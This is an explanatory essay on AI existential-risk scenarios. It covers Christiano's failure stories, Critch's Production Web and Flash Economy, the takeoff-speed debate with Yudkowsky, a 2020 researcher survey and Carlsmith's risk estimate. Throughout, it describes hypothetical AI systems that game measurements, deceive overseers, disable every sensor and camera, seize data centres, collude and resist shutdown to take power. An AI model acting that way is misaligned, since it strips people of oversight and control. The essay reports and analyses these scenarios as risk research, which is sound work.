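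If this is right, no single system gets far enough ahead to defeat everyone else. Even so, a balance of power among AI systems could leave people without control if none of the systems has the goals its developers intended. Christiano put the probability of a slow takeoff at about 70%.

### Part I: you get what you measure

*What failure looks like* has two parts. Part I distinguishes goals that trial and error can reach from goals that it can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages on him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants requires understanding the question, because there is no quick result to score. Machine learning is very good at the first kind of task, and Christiano expected it to widen the existing gap between what institutions can measure and what people want from them.

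One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Imagine a city with 10,000 crimes a year, of which residents report 60%, so the police receive 6,000 reports. The city puts an AI system in charge of police procedures and rewards it when reports fall. The system could cut reports to 4,500 by preventing a quarter of the crimes, or it could reach the same number by preventing none and lowering the share that residents report to 45%.

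At first the system sends patrols to streets with many burglaries, and crime falls. Later, the easiest ways to reduce reports further are a longer reporting form and a polite message explaining that the police rarely recover stolen bicycles. No one has to plan this, because the system tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that lead to fewer reports.

Eventually an official notices that insurance claims for theft haven't fallen. The city adds the claims and an annual survey of residents to the system's target, and the problem goes away. Christiano expected repairs like this to work for a while. But now the system scores better for anything that improves the survey answers, including making people feel safer than they are. Each repair also makes the arrangement more complicated, until no official can follow it and the city needs another AI to look for flaws. The city has to train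 that AI on something measurable too, such as the number of complaints the city receives a year later. In Christiano's account, law enforcement ends up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens, while people report feeling secure.

He expected the same thing to happen across society. Companies that pursue profit would increasingly get it by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who tried to use their wealth to change the world would have advisers who convinced them that they were succeeding. Some countries might slow down but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. People really would get richer for a time, so well-informed people could disagree about whether anything was wrong. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that people had lost control.

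Several readers objected that organisations have always pursued bad measures, and that a sufficiently general AI should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness, but he was describing the methods developers use, which involve trying many things and doing more of whatever works. Another reader expected people to keep up by using AI to improve their own reasoning. This objection is more serious, because Part I depends on human understanding falling behind. However, developers would have to train AI to give true explanations, which is much harder than training it to give explanations that people rate highly.

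### Part II: influence-seeking and a correlated failure

Part II adds influence-seeking systems, which Christiano thought training could easily produce and which he thought would be very hard to remove. If a developer gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to get responsibility. He compared attempts to suppress such systems to an immune system, which works only while it has information that the intruder lacks. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the checking must also be automated, and the AI doing it may seek influence itself.

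For a long time these systems would gain influence by doing useful things, such as making money for their owners and giving reasonable policy advice. Occasionally one would fail openly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a policing system might start seizing resources when officials discovered its misconduct and tried to shut it down. People would broadly understand the danger, but precautions would be expensive and the overall risk hard to estimate. If people were good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to take those precautions.

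Eventually society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems fail together. While people can still replace an influence-seeking system, it loses its position if it misbehaves. Once they can't, it may gain more by securing power in the chaos of such a failure than by continuing to cooperate with institutions that may not survive.

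Christiano thought the failure would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Suppose an attack cuts the power to a large city. The automated policing system, which was not trained for these conditions, closes the main roads, so automated warehouses can no longer deliver to hospitals. Trading systems react to the shortages. Each failure pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for. Some break, others take advantage of the disruption, and frightened people make things worse. People rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but this one would leave behind powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of.

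The loss of control could also happen without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens. They would then try to respond to the emergency through the same automated institutions, which would ignore them again.

Part II resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it involves many systems that people have deliberately deployed. It is also vaguer. One reader who later reread the post found that it left unclear whether AI must control armies or basic infrastructure for the failure to be permanent, and how well the systems must cooperate to stop people from disabling them one at a time. The reader came to think the scenario less likely. The missing details also make it hard to say how capable the AI would have to be, because systems that already ran the armed forces would need much less skill than systems that first had to capture them.

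### Two common misreadings

In a later exchange with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, Christiano made clear that the systems in Part I are general and agentic. They understand the world well and act in it to achieve goals. Readers often think Part I is about narrow tools, like an algorithm that recommends videos, because it is about bad measurements. Christiano has also described the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he considers the main way the problem becomes permanent. The gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and co-authors, by contrast, does not require AI that seeks power.

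Readers have also missed that Christiano's account involves force. An article in *Vox* described Part I as human irrelevance rather than extinction, and took "influence" in Part II to mean skill at persuading people. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI risk, objected in the comments under *What failure looks like* that its wording hid the robot armies. He argued that by the time AI systems come into conflict with humanity, any army worth having would be automated, so the AI systems would control it or build one. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of Part II and that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. He added that people would probably lose before an automated army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a straightforward war.

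He did not expect robots to start killing people soon after things went wrong in Part I. Developers could probably train systems to avoid actions that look unacceptable on video, and the videos would still look fine after people had lost control. He did expect an overt takeover perhaps on the order of a year later, because AI progress would be so rapid by then. He conceded that Part I was misleading because it reads as if the decline might last until humanity had spread to other stars. He focused on the decline because he thought it was the last period when people could still change the outcome.

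Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the post was not a forecast of what would most likely happen. If they failed, he expected them to avoid the most obvious failures for a long time first. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by 10–20%. That figure takes into account the chance that alignment succeeds. If it failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%.

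### Would the most influential systems prevent a catastrophe?

Ngo raised a different objection to Part II, arguing that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and make society more robust. He pointed out that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day. That doesn't make such coups likely, because the leaders have no way to coordinate and commit themselves to what happens afterwards.

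Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI, replied that AI systems could have several reasons to prefer a catastrophe. They might gain influence faster that way, or expect people to take back control if they waited. They could seize human property in the confusion, and people might hand them more power in the hope of ending the crisis. He thought strong coordination was unnecessary, and gave the example of China's warlord era in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders broke away and ruled their own territory. In his view, the main reason today's leaders don't launch coups is that nothing they could do afterwards would serve their values better than the power they already have.

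The example shows that many powerful actors can defect at about the same time without a common plan. But the commanders had their own troops, and central authority had already weakened. This fits Christiano's expectation that the failure would come during a crisis, and it suggests that AI systems would first need considerable independent power. Ngo similarly thought that a group of AI systems would struggle to cause a catastrophe against the opposition of others if each had about as much power as a company has now, but would find it fairly easy if each had as much power as a country.

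Dai also noted that influence-seeking systems might avoid a catastrophe because they expected to gain control of nearly everything anyway. People would then lose most of the future peacefully. Ngo's objection is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden collapse than against a takeover, and Ngo said he mostly doubted whether things would go badly in this particular way.

### Patch after patch in the 2021 story

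Christiano returned to the problem of bad measurements in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He deliberately wrote a story in which society is more competent than he expected and inner misalignment causes surprisingly little trouble, but alignment is somewhat harder and the outcome worse than he expected. The story shows how people could fail even if they noticed problems and fixed them.

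AI systems start by running factories, warehouses and construction sites. Soon they also design the factories, finance them and build the robots that work in them. People are making a lot of money, and the United States is afraid to slow down because a few years' delay could leave it irrelevant next to China. Before long nobody can tell why one factory design is better than another, so people judge by results. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said people might lose track like this because AI systems would be fast, numerous and expert in their fields. People now have to understand what they are automating because they do the work of learning about a new field and applying AI to it, but AI might take over that work too.

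The first failures are easy to understand. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications so that everything seems fine. People respond sensibly by penalising an adviser if anyone later discovers a fraud, correcting the factory's reward when they correct the audit, and checking on the city by satellite. They also audit the auditors and install hundreds of cameras, so that tampering with one shows up on the others.

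A more serious problem follows when untraceable drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort. Governments bring in surveillance and bookkeeping that can trace an attack to whoever is responsible, so every AI system has a reason to avoid causing harm that somebody might report. The measures succeed, but AI systems designed and run them, and people don't understand how they work.

Each repair makes it harder to fake good results, so for a long time an AI gets the best score by doing the job properly. That changes once it can fool every sensor at once. If a system disables 99 of the 100 cameras around a warehouse, the last one records what it did and the system is penalized. If it disables all 100 and stops anyone from coming to look, it gets a perfect score from then on. Christiano had pointed out in earlier work that there are far fewer constraints on what reaches a sensor than on what the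 world is like. Once AI is capable enough, controlling every sensor becomes easier than continuing to improve the world.

People could prevent this if they recognised the danger in time. They train AI watchdogs to warn them, but a watchdog trained to find frightening stories will always find some. Other AI auditors report that all is well, while more sceptical ones insist there is a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people would understand. Inspectors take a factory apart but can't tell what the components are for. In the end, machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and feed themselves good news forever. The machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

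A reader asked why no inspector AI would earn a reward by exposing the plan. Christiano answered that the plan would have to be one that did not look clearly bad to people even after someone had pointed out every problem with it. He admitted that this was one way in which the story was more pessimistic than his real expectations. In his account, the AI systems would compete constantly with one another, as the marketing systems of two hamburger chains would. But many of them would do better in a world where people were deceived, so they might all push in that direction. He had no firm view on whether they would need to coordinate explicitly.

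The story depends on AI being far more capable than people in most fields and controlling most of the physical economy. Christiano noted that systems with an unrelated goal that were only pretending to cooperate would usually take over earlier, because they would only have to stop people from taking back what they controlled, and would not have to control any sensors. He also doubted that a real society would be as competent as the one in the story. AI might commit fraud everywhere while people argued about it, and civilisation could fall apart much sooner. In the story, the world goes from feeling somewhat strange to being unrecognisable in roughly three years. He thought a slower change would be much less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problem.

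### The debate with Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a scathing commentary on *Takeoff speeds*, and he and Christiano then argued about it in an online chat. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents their disagreement as a sequel to Yudkowsky's earlier one with Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that events since 2008 had gone even further against Hanson's view than Yudkowsky had predicted. His examples included AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano replied that AlphaGo looked like a jump because hardly anyone had spent much on Go programs before a large laboratory did. He expected jumps to be much rarer in an industry that had already spent trillions.

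Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect. He again gave the example of chimpanzees, which have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. *Takeoff speeds* had already pointed out that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being economically useful, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful. Yudkowsky replied that the example still proves that a small change in design can produce a mind that is good at vastly more things.

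He also argued that smooth progress in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait, because its operators would notice the rest, but it would act once it could hide everything. He expected regulation to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. For example, a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car but not get approval to sell it before the world ended.

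Christiano's reply concerned what Bostrom called the crossover, when AI doubles the overall speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. This is still an explosion, but it begins slowly enough to give some notice. If the final system could improve itself enormously in a day, some system years earlier could have done the same in a month, and it would have got there first. He allowed one important exception, which was that takeoff would probably be fast if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then started using it once it was very capable.

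| Question | Christiano's prediction | Yudkowsky's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| World economy before AI can end the world | Very likely a year of 10% growth | Growth stays near 5% a year until the end |
| Investment in AI | Trillions of dollars, largely in hope of future profit | Not on that scale, because regulation limits what AI can earn |
| Income from AI coding assistants | Perhaps under $10 million a year at first, then doubling each year | Stagnation or a sudden leap would not surprise him |
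| The first AI able to end the world | An obvious example of technology that already earns trillions | Quite possibly an unusual prototype from the edge of the field |

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet because Yudkowsky's firmest predictions were about the very end. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not claim to have been proved right about events he had not predicted. They eventually settled on mathematics. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano later clarified on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he meant an AI built before the 2025 contest.

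In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the same time limits as human contestants and had no tools or internet access. Yudkowsky had therefore given the better estimate. The agreed stake was one "bit" of credit, a doubling of the odds that his view is the better one, because he had thought the result about twice as likely as Christiano had. The result is stronger evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive than about how suddenly. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the economy by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

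The size of the AI industry, by contrast, is evidence for Christiano's slow takeoff. Suppose a fast takeoff could begin when annual AI revenue is anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue has now passed $10 billion, halfway through those steps, and no takeoff has occurred. This was nearly certain if takeoff is slow and had an even chance if it is fast, so it is about one bit of evidence for Christiano's view. The range is arbitrary, but on these figures this result cancels out the earlier evidence for a fast takeoff.

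Takeoff could still turn out to be fast by Christiano's own test. World output grows by only a few per cent a year, so if AI made it double within a single year before about 2030, there would have been no time for a full four-year doubling first. The takeoff would then count as fast however steadily the technology had improved. *What failure looks like* allows for this possibility. Its account assumes that AI is in use throughout the economy, and Christiano wrote that with a fast enough takeoff he would expect something closer to the sudden single-system takeover that his account was meant to replace.

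## Competition between companies and the 2021 comparison of seven scenarios

Christiano's stories rely on competitive pressure, the incentive to keep deploying AI despite known dangers because rivals will deploy it anyway. In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch made this pressure the main cause of catastrophe in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It contains several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is responsible.

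### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when rival software companies start selling an AI "management assistant". It reads a company's accounts and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and settle quarrels without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

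The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, buildings or electricity, and others use robots to make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from other companies. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

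Human needs could stop determining what such an economy produces. Suppose an automated mine sells copper to a company that makes excavators, and that company sells excavators to the mine. At first, the purpose of this trade is to make telephones and washing machines for people. But if both companies reinvest their earnings, they can keep growing by selling to each other. Customers who want telephones become a smaller and smaller part of their business, although nobody decides to stop serving them.

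In Critch's story, each company aims, loosely speaking, to maximize production in its industry. Its real objective is a huge set of numbers inside its software, which developers tuned early on for good business results. People find it hard to object, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors with no paper trail. The main test in American competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and they appear to be better off. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

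By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then no longer have a reason to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

### Why it might not matter who does what

Critch retells the story with companies automating their engineers first and their managers later. In another version, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose importance. Governments eventually find that they could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. All three versions end in extinction.

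He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead without changing where the group ends up. Competition to produce more has the same effect in the Production Web, because if one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers.

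If this is right, making one company's AI safe, or shutting that company down, would not be enough. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure, for example through agreements that let companies slow down together. Critch thought the two kinds of remedy were complementary and probably both necessary.

His account assumes that competition is very efficient. One reader of the post pointed out that large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automated companies. A utility with a local monopoly, for example, can keep its human managers for now without losing customers. Such delays would give governments more time, but they would stop the process only if they lasted.

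### The Flash Economy

The Flash Economy is a version of the same story that takes little more than a year. A company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build autonomous organisations that arrange deals between businesses and take a cut. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60. By day 90, many can predict how human institutions will behave, including the stock market. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information to make companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150, the organisations have agreements with almost every major company.

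One of these organisations then starts building free solar-powered homes. It hires about 100,000 carpenters and uses robots to help them put up 10,000 houses a day, rising to 100,000 a day by the end of the year. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive free cars and yachts. Early in the second year, the organisations broker a deal to abolish nuclear weapons and send armed drones to press some leaders to sign.

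Three of the organisations then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If no factory ran out, one would become about 280,000 in a week. To avoid fighting, the three organisations divide the planet and the space above it into sectors.

In this story, the technology's makers publish it, so it spreads before any one system can get far ahead. But the story gives weaker support to the idea that it doesn't matter which agents are involved, because organisations that plant news, buy off opponents and threaten heads of state are seeking influence in the ordinary sense. If they had been unwilling to do these things, the story would have gone differently, however strong the competition.

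Critch's *Flash War* is a clearer example. Two countries deter each other with AI that watches for an attack. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other human officials retaliate when it reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, so it makes little difference here whether the AI or the officials retaliate. However, the result is a war rather than an AI takeover.

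### Would AI that served its owners stop the process?

Christiano replied that the Production Web depends on the AI being misaligned in the usual way. A company whose AI really served its shareholders would also automate, trade quickly and produce as much as it could, but he couldn't see why it would then use the proceeds against its shareholders' interests. If oxygen were running out, he argued, AI systems that worked for people would try as hard to secure oxygen as other systems would to secure electricity. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would tell its board and ask for help preventing it.

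Critch answered that the board might already have told the AI not to wait for the board. At first the AI and the board meet regularly to check that the AI's decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will become less faithful to the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach.

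Suppose two rival companies each earn $10 million a year while their boards review their AIs' plans every week. If one drops the reviews, it earns $14 million and its rival earns $4 million. If both drop them, each earns $7 million. Each company earns more by dropping the reviews, whatever its rival does, so both end up with $7 million instead of $10 million. Critch wanted researchers to work on methods of reaching and enforcing agreements in situations like this.

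Christiano thought that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment. Part of his disagreement with Critch was over what "alignment" means. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to treat "nearly perfect" as "perfect". If an AI has a 99.99% chance of preserving what people care about at each step, its chance of doing so through a million steps is practically zero. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way, but the board meetings were meant to correct them.

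They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. In Christiano's example, most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the share would fall by closer to a third. Either way, people could live very well for a long time without being outcompeted.

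Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when a faction that cared only about growth might gain influence inside a company or country, and others might copy it to keep up. He thought such factions would cooperate easily because their aims are simple. Christiano questioned this, arguing that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival because both valued production would lose money and be at a competitive disadvantage.

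Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together account for about two-fifths of the world's economy and a larger share of its AI industry. Their governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than their own extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn political leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

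Christiano's side is more convincing if AI advisers are honest and capable enough to foresee the danger, because they can then warn boards and governments. Critch's point still holds in a narrower form, since competition can lead people to deploy AI before it is that trustworthy and to stop checking it. Rohin Shah thought both failures together made the story plausible, and that largely fixing either one would make it implausible.

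Critch also estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more "cultures", such as rival countries, would race each other into giving up control of their technology this century, and that humanity would die out as a result. He thought a world takeover by a single power or system was several times less likely, at about 3% at most. Both figures are one person's judgement, and both were lower than he would have given three years earlier.

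### Seven scenarios side by side

Later in 2021, researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared Critch's two stories with five others. They found that they could tell the scenarios apart by asking whether AI ability jumps far faster than past progress would suggest, whether one system takes over or many do, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner.

| Scenario | Speed | Systems that take over | Misalignment | When people can no longer recover |
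|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box" (Yudkowsky, Bostrom) | Fast | One | Outer or inner | After the system has improved itself far beyond people |
| Flash Economy (Critch) | Fast | Several | Outer | Around the second year, when the machine economy can defend itself |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer | At no definite moment |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer | When AI can control what people and sensors see |
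| Production Web (Critch) | Slow | Many | Outer, with a cruder objective | When people can no longer shut the companies down |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Inner | During a crisis such as a war or a cyberattack |
| Soft takeoff to a decisive advantage (Kokotajlo) | Slow | One | Outer or inner | When one project has pulled far enough ahead of its rivals |

The last scenario comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. It begins like Christiano's stories, with AI throughout the economy, but one project buys more computing power, improves its AI faster and eventually defeats everyone, including the other AI systems. So a slow takeoff can still end with a single winner. Martin noted that this depends on whether companies' copying of one another speeds up as much as AI research does. If research becomes a hundred times faster while copying stays at today's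 pace, a one-year lead is worth about a century of progress. If copying speeds up just as much, a one-year lead becomes as hard to get as a hundred-year lead is today.

The four slow scenarios with many systems differ mainly in how close the AI's objective comes to what people want. In Part I, the AI pursues measures such as reported life satisfaction. These leave a lot out, but a disaster would still lower them, and Clarke and Martin thought there was perhaps an even chance that some people would be left alive and mostly powerless. The systems in Christiano's later story make the world look good to human judges, which they can do by taking over the cameras. The Production Web's companies only need to produce, so they can ignore what people think once nobody can stop them. In Part II, the AI may have a goal unrelated to its training. In that case, it has to seem to do what people want only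 until it can prevent them from taking back control.

The further an AI's objective is from what people want, the less capable the AI needs to be before it would benefit from turning on them, and the sooner the point of no return comes. Early accidents should also be more frequent and more serious, since training penalises fewer of them, but that makes it harder to explain why people keep using the AI.

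Clarke and Martin classified Part I as a loss of control without any overt seizure of power, although Christiano expected a forcible takeover to follow soon afterwards. Their classification also leaves out how AI systems would treat one another once many existed. Two scenarios can therefore occupy the same place in the table even if the systems cooperate in one and fight in the other.

### What the slow scenarios have to assume

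In a follow-up written with Clarke's help, Martin examined what would have to be true for each scenario to happen. He looked at the decisions people have to get wrong, the strength of competitive pressure, the abilities AI needs to take over, and how well developers can fix misbehaviour with patches (small corrections made after each failure).

In the brain-in-a-box scenario, people may make only one or two fatal decisions, to build the system and perhaps to release it. After that, it improves too fast for competition or patches to matter. In a slow scenario, the AI has to do less, because people have already given it factories, money and machinery. But a slow scenario lasts for years, during which people see things go wrong and could stop.

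The main result of the comparison is that fast scenarios depend on AI becoming extremely capable before anyone can react, while slow scenarios depend on people continuing to deploy AI even though they have time to react.

A slow takeover that requires many bad decisions is more likely if those decisions are connected. Suppose it happens only if ten governments and companies each make a bad decision, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten decide badly is about 11%. If the same competitive pressure drives all ten, they will tend to decide badly together, and the chance could approach 80%. Critch's claim about robust processes implies that the second figure is closer to the truth.

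Martin listed several sources of pressure. Immediate profits from AI encourage companies to cut corners on safety, and governments fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. People who profit from a dangerous system have the money and motive to weaken regulation. The free houses and yachts in the Flash Economy are an extreme version of this. The danger may also be unclear. In Part I, most of the figures officials look at are improving, so ordinary incentives are enough to keep deployment going. The Production Web is more obviously heading for disaster, so keeping deployment going there takes much stronger pressure.

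If patches always work, developers can correct each new system until it is safe. If they never work, accidents keep happening and people may refuse to deploy anything more powerful. Martin thought the most dangerous case was in between, where patches work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones. After each success, people are more willing to hand over responsibility. He and Clarke thought the most workable training methods of the time were leading towards this case, because those methods rewarded AI for producing results that looked good to human judges.

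A society that responds competently to small failures could therefore end up in more danger later, if its repairs hide a problem that they don't solve. Responding badly is also dangerous, because early disasters can leave people unable to act on later warnings. Martin described a further scenario in which AI advisers cause terrible policy mistakes and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone stops them. Each disaster leaves institutions weaker and less trusted, until AI of quite modest ability can take over.

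### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Martin compared AI with two earlier technologies to judge whether people would keep deploying dangerous AI. The hopeful comparison is nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not use in every war where they might have brought a temporary advantage. Richard Ngo had similarly argued that people usually restrict harmful uses of a technology, and that an unprecedented danger should produce unprecedented support for stopping it.

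The comparison works best if a smaller version of the disaster has already happened, the harm follows quickly from the decision, and everyone knows beforehand that the result will be catastrophic. Nuclear war meets these conditions well. A leader who launches a nuclear attack can expect retaliation within the hour, and everyone knows what happened to Hiroshima.

Martin's comparison also leaves out a difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments could build thousands of nuclear weapons and avoid using them because a weapon can deter an enemy without being fired, but a company earns nothing from an AI system it never runs. Restraint therefore requires a much greater sacrifice with AI, and the better historical parallel for deployment may be the buildup of nuclear arsenals, which continued for decades despite the danger.

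Martin took the discouraging comparison, climate change, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Emissions continued because burning fuel brings immediate benefits, while most of the damage comes later and falls on other people. Carlsmith pointed out that AI failures might be faster and easier to trace, but he still found the comparison sobering.

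Whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or climate change depends on the scenario. If an AI system seizes a city's police equipment and its makers go to prison days later, people are likely to treat AI more like nuclear weapons. Part II includes open failures of this kind, and Christiano's main explanation for why people carry on after them was the cost of precautions. The Production Web and Part I resemble climate change for most of their course, because the benefits come first and no single failure is clearly the one that matters.

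The slow scenarios' assumption is therefore easiest to believe where the harm is gradual and the gains are large. Even then it isn't certain, because control of the AI industry is concentrated in far fewer governments than control of the world's farms, cars and power stations, so an agreement on AI should be easier to reach.

### What researchers expected in 2020

In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which scenarios they thought most likely, and 75 (56%) replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and then give the probability that each scenario was how it happened. The results appeared in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021).

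| Scenario | Mean share |
|---|---|
| One hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world ("Superintelligence") | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The three takeover scenarios received about half the total, divided almost equally. The shares are approximate. Respondents could leave out any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and the published summary implies a somewhat higher combined figure for war and misuse.

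Respondents disagreed with one another, even though their average estimates were nearly tied across scenarios. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, yet 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die roll).

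The shares don't show how likely any scenario is. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and gives "Superintelligence" a 16% share puts that scenario's probability at about 0.3%. For someone who thinks the overall chance is 50%, the same share means 8%. A share can also change when people change their minds about the alternatives. For example, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since they first worked in the field. They may have come to doubt a sudden takeover, or only to expect something else to happen first.

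The categories also don't match the three routes neatly. A case counted under Part I only if neither of the other two takeover scenarios also occurred. A gradual loss of control that ended in a coup by AI systems would therefore count under Part II, even if the gradual loss had made the coup possible. The survey had no separate answer for collusion, and Critch had not yet published the Production Web. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped and described their results as no more than "signposts".

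Carlier and his colleagues surveyed only people who worked on AI safety or governance, most of whom presumably already took the danger seriously, so the answers are better evidence of what that community was worried about than of what AI researchers in general believed. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) compares the survey with one from 2012–14, in which estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differed by field. People in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about 20%, and people in ordinary technical AI research gave about 7%.

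No later survey appears to ask the same question. AI Impacts reports a large survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%, but that figure covers all routes together. The 2020 shares also predate ChatGPT and the widespread use of AI agents, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would answer now.

The survey shows that the people who had thought most about these scenarios had not settled on one of them. At the time, far more had been written about "Superintelligence" than about the others, and the respondents' estimates did not justify that imbalance.

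### Carlsmith's estimate for all routes together

Carlsmith tried to estimate the risk without choosing a route. His 2021 report on power-seeking AI breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
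| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. The product is sensitive to modest changes, and raising both of the 40% figures to 60% would bring it to nearly 12%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

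None of the premises specifies whether one system takes over or many, or whether the misalignment is outer or inner. Carlsmith confirmed in a discussion of Clarke and Martin's comparison that he meant the analysis to cover nearly all of these cases. Competitive pressure enters the analysis mainly through the incentives to deploy AI and the difficulty of correcting it afterwards. Carlsmith thought a fast takeoff or recursive self-improvement could make an important difference, but that serious risks could arise without them.

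Carlsmith's chain of premises doesn't cover cases where AI causes harm without seeking power, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and co-authors later described. His estimate also can't be combined with the survey to get a probability for each route, because the survey's shares include war and misuse, which his estimate leaves out, and average the views of people who may have disagreed with him about every premise.

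## Whether many AI systems would collude or check one another

Most of the seven scenarios that Clarke and Martin compared involve many AI systems. Many systems could be safer than one if they exposed one another's misconduct, but if they colluded, people would face something close to a single opponent.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

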